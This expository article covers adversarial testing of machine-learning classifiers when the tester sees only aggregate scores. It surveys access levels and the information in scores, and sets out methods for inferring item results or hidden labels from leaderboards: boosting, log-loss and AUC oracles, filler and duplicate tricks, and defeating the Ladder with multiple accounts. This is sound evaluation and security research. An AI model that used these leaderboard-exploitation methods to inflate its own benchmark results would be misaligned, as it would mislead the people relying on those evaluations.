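# Adversarial testing when the tester sees only scores

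## What a breaker is allowed to see

An adversarial test is a set of inputs that someone writes to make a system fail. The system is usually a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from examples to do a task such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones or naming the object in a photograph. Such a model can do very well on ordinary data and still fail on inputs that no person would find hard. Researchers write adversarial tests to find those inputs before users or attackers do.

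The target system is the model under attack, and the breaker is whoever writes the inputs (a person, a team, sometimes another program). An item is one input and the answer that counts as correct. The breaker sends items for scoring in a batch called a submission. Tests differ widely in what they let the breaker see. Some breakers can give the target system any input they like and read each answer. Others get a single number for the whole submission, or nothing until the test is over, and have to work quite differently.

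### Ordinary and adversarial test sets

Most tests of machine-learning models are not adversarial. A developer trains the model on part of a large dataset and measures its accuracy on the rest. The test items come from the same source as the training data, in the same proportions, and statisticians call them i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). The score is therefore a fair forecast of how the model will do on more data from that source.

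An overall score is a poor guide to how a model handles anything rare. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a model can ignore negation and lose very little, because negation is rare and training barely penalises the mistake. They ran a contest, Build It Break It, The Language Edition, in which breakers altered real sentences from film reviews to trip up other teams' classifiers. In their example, "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!" Both sentences are favourable, but a crude classifier may take "mad" for a sign of dislike. A pair counted as a break only if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, so that the small difference between them pointed to the cause.

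Items like these have no fixed source, which affects what can be concluded from a good result. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) reported on a 2017 contest between programs that subtly altered photographs and classifiers meant to withstand the changes. They noted that evaluation is simple with i.i.d. data, since one can measure the error on the test set. But an attacker sends inputs from a distribution that nobody knows in advance, so a classifier that survives every attack its developer prepared may still fail against one the developer did not think of.

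A bad result needs as much care as a good one. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a benchmark for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), human writers tried to fool a model. According to the paper, the test sets contain only verified items the model got wrong, so that model necessarily scores zero on them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) therefore calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Bowman and Dahl (2021) go further in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, arguing that the fashion for adversarial sets guarantees poor scores while obscuring the abilities a benchmark ought to measure.

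This is a strong objection to using adversarial test sets to rank models, but a weaker one to using them to find faults. If an item is fair and the system fails it, the system has a fault, even if ordinary data would rarely reveal it. An adversarial test set is best read as a collection of faults that doesn't show how often they occur.

### Four levels of access

Suppose the target system is a hidden sentiment classifier. A breaker writes 50 items, 25 with idioms like "mad for" and 25 with negations like "not a dull minute". The classifier gets 30 right and 20 wrong.

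Under blind access, the breaker gets no feedback from the target system before the final test, so learns nothing from these 50 items. Any belief that idioms are the weak spot comes from what the breaker already knew about similar classifiers.

Under score-only access, the breaker gets one overall score per submission and no results for single items. Here the breaker learns only that the classifier got 60% of the 50 items right. If the next batch scores 40%, the breaker knows it was harder. But the breaker can't tell which 20 items failed. They might all be idioms, all negations, or ten of each, and the score is consistent with all of the roughly 47 trillion ways to choose 20 items out of 50. The score also can't rule out that the breaker labelled a few items wrongly and the classifier was right about them. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos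 and colleagues, 2019) describes the clearest published case, a fact-checking contest in which breakers could submit 50 items twice a day and got back only the scores of eight systems.

Probing means sending one input at a time and using each answer to choose the next. A breaker who probes learns which 20 items failed. If 18 of them are idioms, the obvious next step is to test more idioms. The breaker can also take one failed sentence and change it a word at a time until the classifier gets it right, which identifies the word that caused the failure.

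A breaker learns more when the classifier's answers include confidence values, such as "hostile, 0.58" instead of just "hostile". Even the 30 items that the classifier got right become informative, since a correct answer at 0.51 is much closer to a failure than one at 0.99. Answers without confidence values are still enough for a determined breaker. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a method for image classifiers that uses only the final decision. It tries small random changes and follows the border between images that fool the classifier and images that don't. On standard vision tasks, the alterations it needed were about as small as those from methods that read the model's internals. However, it needs the decision on every image it tries, which a score-only breaker doesn't have.

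White-box access opens up the internals themselves: the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error grows as each part of the input changes. In place of trial and error, the breaker can calculate which small change to a photograph would do the most damage. (With text the calculation is less direct, because there is no such thing as a slightly different word.)

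Each level of access includes the one before it. A breaker with the weights can run the model to get its answers, and a breaker with 50 answers can calculate the 60% score, but nobody can recover the 50 answers from that score.

### Where published classifications draw the lines

Researchers have sorted attackers by access many times, and score-only access keeps falling through the gaps.

Kurakin and colleagues list three situations for an attacker. In the white-box one, the attacker knows the model completely. In "black box with probing", the attacker knows little about the model but can feed it inputs and observe outputs. In "black box without probing", the attacker can't query the model and has to build inputs that fool most models. Their contest seems to fall between the two black-box situations. It asked for attacks on unknown classifiers, but the organisers also held three optional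 development rounds in August and September, scored the entries in each, and meant participants to use them for testing. A team could get a score in August and enter a revised program in September, but it couldn't query the classifiers directly.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the same division. Its interactive adversary can send any input to the target model, receive the predicted label, and use the labels so far to choose the next input. Its non-interactive adversary sends no inputs, but it knows the model's architecture and training procedure and can draw on the same kind of data.

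Success in this scheme is the error rate over the *m* inputs that the adversary finally produces:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big(\arg\max h(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

The expression inside the sum is 1 when the model's top answer for an altered input differs from the true label *y* and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the 50 items above, it comes to 20/50, or 0.4. This error rate is one minus the accuracy that a score-only breaker receives. Tramèr and colleagues compute it once, at the end, to grade the attack, and neither of their black-box adversaries receives it to guide the next attempt.

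The most detailed classification of attacker access comes from *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers. One axis is whether access is "interactive", meaning that the attacker can query the target before sending the final input. A malware writer who can't test a program on the victim's detector does not have interactive access. A separate axis covers what each query returns, which may be a label alone, or confidence values for the top few labels or for all of them. The remaining axes concern the data the attacker starts with. Score-only access could count as interactive, since the breaker can adjust between submissions, but one percentage per 50 inputs is far less feedback than one label per input, the least informative kind in the classification.

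Auditors of commercial AI systems use a similar set of access levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs, querying the system and analysing the outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it in much the same way and describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add a lowest level for no access before release and a middle, grey-box level for a partial view of the internals.

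| Level | Kurakin and colleagues | Tramèr and colleagues | Suya and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | black box without probing | non-interactive black-box | no interactive access | no access before release |
| Score-only | no term | no term | no term | no term |
| Probing, bare answers | black box with probing | interactive black-box | interactive, hard-label | black-box |
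| Probing, with confidence values | black box with probing | interactive, with class scores | interactive, top-k or complete vector | grey-box |
| White-box | white box | white-box | outside the review | white-box |

Most of the confusion here comes from the term "black-box", which in security papers nearly always means that the attacker can query a model and see its individual answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes black-box evasion as querying a trained model on various samples and obtaining its predictions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should have it as a minimum. Score-only access is weaker still. Readers should therefore check whether the attackers in a black-box study saw individual answers, because if they did, a breaker who sees only scores may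 not be able to achieve the same result.

The term "score" is also ambiguous. In what NIST calls a score-based attack, the attacker uses the model's confidence scores for each input, which provide more information than a single score for a whole test set.

### Why organisers withhold the answers

The owner of a target system often doesn't want to show it. In the film-review contest, Ettinger and colleagues considered asking builders for their code but decided against it, so the builders ran their own systems and sent in predictions. Breakers saw how the systems had labelled some ordinary sentences, but they could not try out their own items before the scoring. Companies have more to lose from disclosure. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who receives log-probabilities, a form of confidence value, may be able to work out a commercial model's size and architecture, though they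 think safeguards can probably contain the risk. In other cases, an attacker may have no way to query the system directly, and Tramèr and colleagues give the model inside a self-driving car as an example.

Computing power and staff time can also limit how much access a tester gets. The 2017 image contest drew 156 attack programs and 107 defences in its final round. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 images and passed the results to every defence, which makes up to 83 million classifications. They used 100 cloud machines and set a limit of 500 seconds per hundred images. Answering individual queries from every team would have added to this load. Charnock and colleagues also note that companies may lack staff with the experience or time to set up deeper access safely.

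A subtler reason applies when the organiser wants to compare several target systems. Items that a breaker develops against one system tend to hurt that system most. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this with a program that filters an existing test set. The program trains many weak classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items and removes the items they classify easily. The researchers repeated the filtering on four language datasets, using representations from 18 different models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model did much worse when it shared its pretrained base with the filtering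 model.

Unlike a breaker who can only probe the model, the filter in that experiment reads internal representations, and it selects existing items rather than writing new ones. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same tilt in sets that people wrote while probing a model, including *Adversarial NLI*, but had too few sets to say much. Some of the reshuffling may also be noise, since models that all score close to chance easily swap ranks.

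Later checks on other benchmarks are more reassuring. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to build tests of code security, reports no systematic bias for or against the models that built them. When a separate group of models built 40 alternative scenarios, the ranking of the tested models hardly changed (a rank correlation above 0.9). *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. Models from those families scored higher than outsiders, but the paper attributes the gap to some of the families being strong anyway. Neither result contradicts the filtering experiment. Selecting questions by a model's failures affects the results differently from selecting them by its refusals or having it help write the test, and a probing breaker collects failures. An organiser who lets breakers question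 one target at length, and the others not at all, should expect that target to look worse than it is.

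## How much a score reveals

A score over 50 pass-or-fail items can take only 51 values, from none right to all 50 right, which limits what a breaker can learn from it. The score carries at most log₂ 51 bits, or about 5.7, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The organiser, who has the 50 individual results, can get up to 50 bits, about nine times as much.

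The hidden sentiment classifier got 30 of 50 items right. Before the score came back, there were 2⁵⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers, about 1.1 quadrillion. The 60% score left the 47 trillion counted earlier, or one in 24, so it provided 4.6 bits of information. A score of 50% would have left one in nine. A score of 100% or zero would have shown whether each answer was right. But a mixed batch rarely produces such an extreme score, and averaged over all possible results, a single score can't provide more than 5.7 bits.

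The breaker can regroup the same items and submit them again. To identify the failed items whatever the pattern, the breaker needs a different sequence of scores for every pattern. There are at most 51ᵏ sequences of *k* scores, so

$$51^k \geq 2^{50}.$$

Eight scores can form 46 trillion different sequences, which is too few, and nine can form 2.3 quadrillion. The breaker therefore needs at least nine scores in the worst case.

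This count doesn't show that nine are enough. Middling scores are much more common than extreme ones, so a typical score gives less information than the maximum. If the classifier has an even chance on each item, nearly all scores fall between 18 and 32 right, and a score gives 3.9 bits on average. Kjos-Hanssen (2026) explains in *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* that, in general, a count over *n* items usually falls in a window whose width grows only with √*n*. It therefore gives about ½ log₂ *n* bits (plus a constant), rather than the log₂ *n* that the number of possible scores would allow.

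The ceiling depends heavily on the form of the feedback:

| Feedback on 50 items | Possible outcomes | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| One score, rounded to the nearest 10 points | 11 | 3.5 |
| One exact score | 51 | 5.7 |
| Five exact scores, one for each category of 10 items | 161,051 | 17.3 |
| The result of every item | 1.1 quadrillion | 50 |

### The coin-weighing problem

Mathematicians worked out how to combine such scores in the 1960s, for a puzzle about coins. In *On Two Problems of Information Theory* (1963), Erdős and Rényi considered *n* coins that look alike, some of them false and lighter than the rest. A scale shows the total weight of any group of coins, which gives the number of false ones in it. The puzzle is to find all the false coins in as few weighings as possible. The breaker has the same problem, with items in place of coins, failures in place of false coins and submissions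 in place of weighings. The problem is also called quantitative group testing, which *Group Testing* (2019), a survey, contrasts with ordinary group testing, where each test shows only whether the group contains any defective item.

Erdős and Rényi's smallest useful example uses three weighings to find which of four coins are false. Each weighing gives a score, the number of false coins in the group. The groups are coins 1, 2 and 3; coins 1, 3 and 4; and coins 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 2. Coin 1 is in all three groups and every other coin is in exactly two, so the scores add up to an odd number only if coin 1 is false. Here they add up to 5, so coin 1 is false. The second group contains only one false coin, so coins 3 and 4 are good. The first group contains two, so coin 2 is also false.

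The saving grows slowly with the number of coins. By the same counting as above, Erdős and Rényi showed that *n* coins need at least *n*/log₂(*n*+1) weighings. They then raised the bound for large *n* to about 2*n*/log₂ *n*, using the fact that most counts fall near the middle. They also proved that some plan with about 3.17*n*/log₂ *n* weighings always works, by showing that a random choice of groups is likely to succeed. Bernt Lindström, and independently David Cantor and William Mills, soon closed the gap with explicit plans that achieve the lower figure. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of weighings that works when all the groups are fixed in advance, then

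$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{M(n)\,\log_2 n}{n} = 2.$$

For 50 items, Kjos-Hanssen's formulas give a range of 14 to 23 submissions. At the FEVER 2.0 fact-checking contest's limit of two submissions a day, a breaker would need one to two weeks to work out the individual results in a single batch.

A breaker can also choose each group after seeing the previous score. Bshouty notes in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* that the counting bound of roughly *n*/log₂ *n* still applies, so choosing groups this way can at best halve the number of submissions when *n* is large. It helps much more if failures are rare. The breaker scores the whole batch, then scores half of it, gets the other half's count by subtraction, drops any half with no failures, and splits again. Finding a single failure among 50 items this way takes about six submissions after the first.

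### Reading single items from a score

A much simpler way for a breaker to learn the result of one particular item is to submit that item alone. The score is then 0% or 100%, so the submission is a probe. An organiser who wants to give score-only access therefore has to set a minimum batch size.

A minimum batch size doesn't stop the breaker from learning individual results, though. If the target system is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input, the breaker can resubmit 49 of the 50 items unchanged and replace the last one. If the score rises by two points, the system got the new item right and the old one wrong. If it falls by two points, the reverse is true. If it stays the same, the two items had the same result, so a breaker who already knows the old result knows the new one too. The easiest way to isolate one item's result is to fill the other 49 places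 with sentences like "I love this movie!" that the classifier is sure to get right. The score is then 100% if the classifier gets the remaining item right and 98% if it gets it wrong.

Erdős and Rényi used this trick in the second of their two problems, guessing a hidden string of zeros and ones when told only how many positions match. They started with a guess of all ones and changed one digit at a time, and each change raised or lowered the count by one. Every guess was as long as the string, so a rule about length wouldn't have hindered them.

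If the organiser accepts repeated items, the breaker can learn the results for several items from one submission. The breaker includes item A once, B twice, C four times, D eight times and E sixteen times, and fills the other 19 places with easy sentences. Each of the 32 possible patterns of failure among the five items produces a different total, so one score shows which of the five failed. Testing 50 items this way takes ten submissions, one more than the theoretical minimum. Rejecting duplicates prevents this. A breaker might get reworded copies past the filter, but the system may not treat them all alike.

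An organiser who rounds scores to the nearest ten points will usually hide a two-point change, but the breaker can get around this by choosing filler that puts the score near a rounding boundary. Suppose a 50-item test has 42 items that the system is sure to get right and seven that it is sure to get wrong. If the system gets the remaining item right, it scores 86%, which rounds to 90. If it gets that item wrong, it scores 84%, which rounds to 80. The breaker can easily create the seven sure failures if nobody checks labels until the end, because an obviously favourable sentence labelled "hostile" counts as a mistake by the system.

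Random outputs interfere more with these tricks. Many language models pick their words partly by chance, so they may answer the same item differently each time. Suppose each of the 50 items has a one-in-ten chance of departing from its usual result. The total then varies by about two items between identical runs, which hides a one-item difference. To detect that difference reliably, the breaker would have to send each version of the batch about 70 times and compare the averages. If the filler were so easy that the system slipped on each item only once in a hundred times, fewer than ten repeats would be enough. So random outputs protect single items only to the extent that the breaker lacks dependable filler. *Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problems with the Presence of Noise* (Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2011) gives a fast method for the weighing problem with unreliable readings, so noise doesn't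 rule out the cleverer plans either.

With any of these tricks, a submission that could have tested 50 new items tests only between one and five.

### Sampling error

Most breakers want to know whether a suspected weakness is real, which is a broader question than which items failed. For example, they may want to know whether idioms confuse the classifier more than negations do. An attack family is a group of items built on one such suspicion. The 50 idiom items in a submission are a sample of all the idiom items the breaker could have written, and another 50 would have scored somewhat differently.

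The standard error measures how much. For a true score *p* and *n* items it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 50, the standard error is 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. At 95% confidence, a breaker who sees a score of 30% can conclude only that the family's true score is between about 17% and 43%.

Comparing two families is even harder, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the classifier truly gets 30% of idiom items and 40% of negation items right. The usual standard is a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level) and detects a real one 80% of the time (80% power). To meet that standard, the breaker needs about 350 items per family, or seven 50-item submissions for each. A five-point difference needs about 1,400 items per family, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed. Larger differences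 need far fewer, and about 15 items per family are enough to tell a true score of 40% from one of 90%. One 50-item submission per family is enough when the true scores are about 30% and 58%.

This is why score-only search works for choosing between families of items but rarely for choosing between wordings. Switching from negations to idioms can move the score by tens of points. Changing "mad for" to "crazy about" in every item will more likely move it by a few points, which the breaker can't distinguish from chance.

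Two wordings of the same 50 items should be compared with a paired test, which compares the results item by item and ignores whatever the two versions have in common. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) recommends paired tests for comparing competition entries, because entries tend to fail on the same items and pairing then gives the test far more power. But a paired test needs the item results, and a breaker who sees only the totals doesn't have them. Suppose the new wording lowers the score by four points, or two items. The breaker can't tell whether only two items changed, both from right to wrong, which would make the standard error of the change less than three points, or whether twelve changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, which would make it more than nine.

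A breaker who searches through many families is also likely to find one that scores low by chance. If 20 families are equally hard, with a true score of 30%, and the breaker makes one 50-item submission for each, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 18% on average. The breaker may take that family for the system's weak spot, but 50 fresh items from it will probably score about 30%.

An organiser who rounds scores to the nearest ten points adds an error of about three points to a sampling error of 6.5, for a combined error of about seven. A breaker who compares whole families would hardly notice the difference, but one who targets single items has to build the filler described above.

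### Learning hidden labels from a leaderboard

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives contestants the test inputs but withholds the correct labels. Contestants submit guesses, receive a score and see their rank on a public leaderboard. A dishonest contestant may try to infer the labels from the scores, whereas a breaker already knows the labels and wants to infer the system's answers. Researchers have worked out in detail how much contestants can learn about the labels this way.

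Blum and Hardt described a boosting attack. The contestant submits *k* random lists of labels for a test with two possible labels, discards the lists that got less than half right, and takes a majority vote among the rest on each item. A list that scores slightly above half has only a small advantage over chance, but these advantages add up in the vote. Blum and Hardt proved that, with probability 2/3, the final list beats chance by a margin proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of scored items. The contestant never looks at the inputs, so the gain doesn't reflect any ability to predict labels from them. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels counted towards the public score, and the final list remained at chance level on the other 8,000.

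Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran a version of the boosting attack on 1,000 hidden labels and raised the leaderboard accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 within about 1,000 submissions. Changing one label at a time would have recovered all 1,000 labels in the same number of submissions, and a coin-weighing plan would need roughly 200. Boosting is less efficient, but it still works when every score is off by as much as 1/√*n*. For 1,000 labels, that is about three percentage points, while a single label is worth only a tenth of a point. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, much too finely to hinder the attack.

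Some scoring rules reveal far more about the correct labels than accuracy does. Under log-loss, the contestant submits a probability for each possible label, and the score is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct label. The contestant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of correct labels produces a different score. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, tried this in the first stage of a contest on cervical cancer screening, with 512 test images in three categories. Whitehill worked out the labels of six images per submission for most of the attack and recovered all 512 in fewer than 100 submissions, without training a classifier. The resulting perfect score ranked fourth out of 848. When the organisers later ranked everyone on a larger test set, the same entry fell to 225th.

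*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single log-loss score can reveal every label in a test set if the score has enough digits. The contestant assigns a different prime number to each item and chooses the probabilities so that the product of the primes for items with label 1 can be recovered from the score. In the paper's five-item example, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and the product is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth items have label 1. Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one, and it can be just as revealing on a tiny test. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives a four-item example in which an AUC of 0.75 leaves only one possible set of labels.

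With these measures, a score reveals much more when it is reported to more decimal places. Whitehill simulated the log-loss attack on a leaderboard that scored only part of the test set, and rounded the scores to different numbers of decimal places. The attack recovered 93.6% of the labels from scores with five decimal places but 38.8% from scores with one, little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

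### The Ladder and its limits

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that withholds most scores. Their Ladder mechanism compares each new submission with the contestant's best so far. If the error is lower than the previous best by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it goes on showing the old one:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} [R_S(f_t)]_\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

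Here *R_S(f_t)* is the error of submission *t* on the hidden labels and *R_t* is the displayed figure. The Ladder limits overfitting by revealing few bits. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of five percentage points the displayed figure can improve only about 20 times, however often the contestant submits. The boosting attack needs a usable score from about half of its random lists, and the Ladder hardly ever gives one. As a result, the gap between the displayed figure and the true error of the best submission grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root. The Ladder has little effect on honest contestants. When Blum and Hardt re-ran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition through a version that sets its own step, the top ten changed by only a few places.

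Zheng pointed out that the guarantee applies to each account. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission has no previous best to beat, so the Ladder shows every score and gives no protection. Hiding scores and publishing only exact ranks doesn't work either, because a contestant with two accounts can submit lists that differ in one label and see which account ranks higher. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found another attack that biases the original Ladder, and proposed a version that adds random noise to both the comparison and the displayed score. This lowered the guaranteed error from around *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−2/5).

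*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that publish several scores per submission, as most language-model benchmarks now do. It shows that the Ladder's advantage depends on having a single ranking. When users can weight the scores as they like, many more submissions count as the best under some weighting, and each one releases information. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needed for reliable results grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is about as large as that logarithm, the test set needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, the logarithm is about 20 and the square root is 1,000, ignoring constants.

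They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their entries were routers, programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random. A final router instead followed the majority vote of the routers that had done well. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final router came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials on average. When it showed the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks, the average rose to 95.2%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. The final router never came first on the held-out questions.

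These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and ordinary use seems to do much less harm. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting, where scores rise only on the reused test items. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) discusses fresh test images that researchers collected for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used photograph collections. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old. The paper adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every competing model on the test set. Ordinary use may do less harm because, as Blum and Hardt plausibly suggest, developers who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

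ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and programs find hard. Four competitions used the same 100 hidden tasks from its first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that contestants received about 10,000 scores on those tasks, and warns that they could infer what the tasks were like by changing their programs and seeing how the scores moved. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed using one hidden set for leaderboard scores and another for the final result. The organisers had adopted this by the next contest, with 120 tasks in each set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

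### How far the comparison carries over

The bit counting, the coin-weighing plans and the one-item change apply to both breakers and contestants, since both receive a total over hidden right-or-wrong results. A breaker could also copy the boosting attack by submitting random selections from a pool of candidate items and keeping the items that appear most often in low-scoring batches. Going by Zheng's simulation, this would take about as many submissions as there are items in the pool, so it would be no faster than changing one item at a time.

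A contestant, however, has a fixed set of unknowns, such as 1,000 labels, and every score adds information about that same set. A breaker keeps writing new items, each of which brings a new unknown. Knowing everything about the last 50 results helps only if it suggests what to write next, and for that the breaker needs a theory of why those items failed. Contestants in the ARC competitions were in a similar position, because they never saw the tasks and had to guess what they were generally like.

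The contestant also has more control over what a score reveals. Under log-loss, the contestant sets the weight of every item in the total by choosing the probabilities. A breaker can't choose the target system's confidence, so the prime-number trick isn't available, and repeating items is a clumsy substitute. Several scores per submission would help a breaker, but how much depends on what they measure. With five category scores for one system, a breaker can test five families at once, though with only ten items each. Breakers in the fact-checking contest received the scores of eight systems, which carry up to 45 bits in total, but that information is spread over eight separate sets of 50 results.

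The largest difference is in what the attacker ends up with. Whitehill's perfect score did not measure any ability to screen for cancer, and it collapsed on new images. But a breaker who learns from scores alone that a deterministic system fails on a certain sentence has found a real failure, provided the label is right. Overfitting becomes a problem when the breaker uses the same scores both to choose a family of sentences and to support a claim about the whole family or about other systems.

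## Writing items without seeing the system's answers

A breaker can use scores to learn which of two attack families is harder for the system, but has to think of the families first. A breaker who can probe the system often gets an idea by accident after seeing an odd answer. Without probing, the breaker has to get ideas from the data the system learned from, the language it has to handle, and whatever is public about how it works.

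### Where hypotheses come from

Many developers publish their training data, and a breaker can search it for gaps. Suppose a fact-checking program was trained on thousands of claims of the form "X was directed by Y". The data may contain no claims of the form "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y", though few readers would find that wording any harder. The breaker lists the most common patterns in the data and rewrites them into rare ones.

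Testers can also draw on their knowledge of the language. For Utrecht University's entry in the 2017 film-review contest, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017, *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*) looked for small edits that change the meaning a lot. They turned "Pride and Prejudice is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" into a complaint by replacing "is" with "could have been". The edit kept every word of praise, and almost all the classifiers missed the change. *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) describes the Ohio State entry, which used grammar, word meaning, world knowledge and pragmatics (what a speaker implies without saying). One edit changed "I think it's a sweet film" to "I think it's a film", which is too faint to count as praise. Another replaced the feather in "as pretty and light as a feather" with a brick.

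If the breaker knows or can guess how the system is built, they can largely deduce some of its weaknesses. One classifier in the contest, called Strawman, treated a review as a collection of single words and two-word sequences. Ohio State took a review that praised a film's sentiments "but" found the execution lacking, and swapped its two halves, which made it favourable. The swap keeps nearly all the words and word pairs, so a classifier like Strawman has little basis for changing its answer. Four of the six classifiers got the swapped version wrong. Utrecht's team added the grade "A+" to a string of insults, and all six misclassified it, probably because they discard such characters before processing the text.

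Informed guesses can still be wrong. Ohio State's team expected edits that required world knowledge to be hard for the classifiers, but these broke them least often of the team's four kinds of edit. Four of the team's 99 pairs broke none of the classifiers. In one, "This is one of the worst movies of the year" became "This is not one of the worst movies of the year", and the team labelled both sentences negative. A classifier could get both right either by interpreting the faint praise correctly or by treating "worst" as a sign of a negative review.

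### What a minimal pair can show

A minimal pair is two items that differ in one small respect, like the paired sentences in the film-review contest. The contest's instructions, on the University of Maryland's *Build It, Break It* page, told breakers to take a sentence from a supplied list, edit it as little as possible and label both versions. Breakers were to judge whether an edit was small enough by asking what they could conclude about the system if it got one sentence right and the other wrong. Changing "horrible" to "wonderful" in "Every actor in this movie is horrible" makes a valid but poor pair, because even a crude classifier will get both right.

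If the system gets both sentences wrong, the breaker learns little, because something other than the edit may have caused the errors. If it gets both right, it either interpreted the edit correctly or reached the answer some other way, as with "worst".

A break (one sentence right, the other wrong) shows that a classifier is either insensitive to the edit or oversensitive to it, depending on the labels. When the edit reverses the correct label, a classifier that ignores the edit gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one right and always breaks. When the edit leaves the label alone, as when "love" becomes "mad for", a classifier breaks only by reacting to a change that shouldn't matter. Ohio State's results fit this well. Of its 87 label-reversing pairs, 72 broke more than half the classifiers, while none of its 12 label-preserving pairs did. Mahler and colleagues thought those 12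 edits had left too many clues to the original sentiment, which is much the same explanation.

Break rates also need a baseline. A classifier that guesses at random between two labels gets exactly one sentence right in half of all pairs, so a 50% break rate does not show that the breaker was skilled.

Pairs are much less useful when the breaker sees only scores, because a total doesn't show which pairs broke, meaning the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one. If a breaker submits 25 label-reversing pairs together as 50 items, a classifier that ignores every edit scores exactly 50%, and one that guesses scores about the same. The breaker learns more by putting 50 originals in one submission and their 50 edited versions in the next. If the classifier gets 45 originals right (90%) but only 20 edited versions (40%), it must have got both sentences right in 15 to 20 pairs, so between 25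 and 30 pairs broke.

### Build It Break It, The Language Edition

The 2017 contest gave breakers slightly more than blind access, since they saw each classifier's predictions for 500 ordinary review sentences. The organisers planned to release the predictions a week before the breakers' pairs were due. After the breakers submitted their pairs, the organisers shuffled all the sentences and sent them to the builders to label. Three of the six classifiers came from contestants, and the organisers added the other three.

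Ettinger and colleagues scored breaker *j* with the formula

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{acc}_i \,\frac{\text{break}(i,j)}{|D_j|},$$

where *N* is the number of classifiers, acc*ᵢ* is classifier *i*'s accuracy on the ordinary sentences, break(*i*, *j*) is the number of the breaker's pairs that broke it, and |*D_j*| is the size of the breaker's set. Breaking an accurate classifier therefore earned more than breaking a poor one.

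| Breaker team | How it made its pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | by hand, from linguistic knowledge | 31.17 |
| Ohio State | by hand, with four kinds of edit | 28.66 |
| Melbourne | by program, with some human supervision | 19.28 |
| VTeX, a company in Vilnius | by program, then selected by hand | 7.48 |

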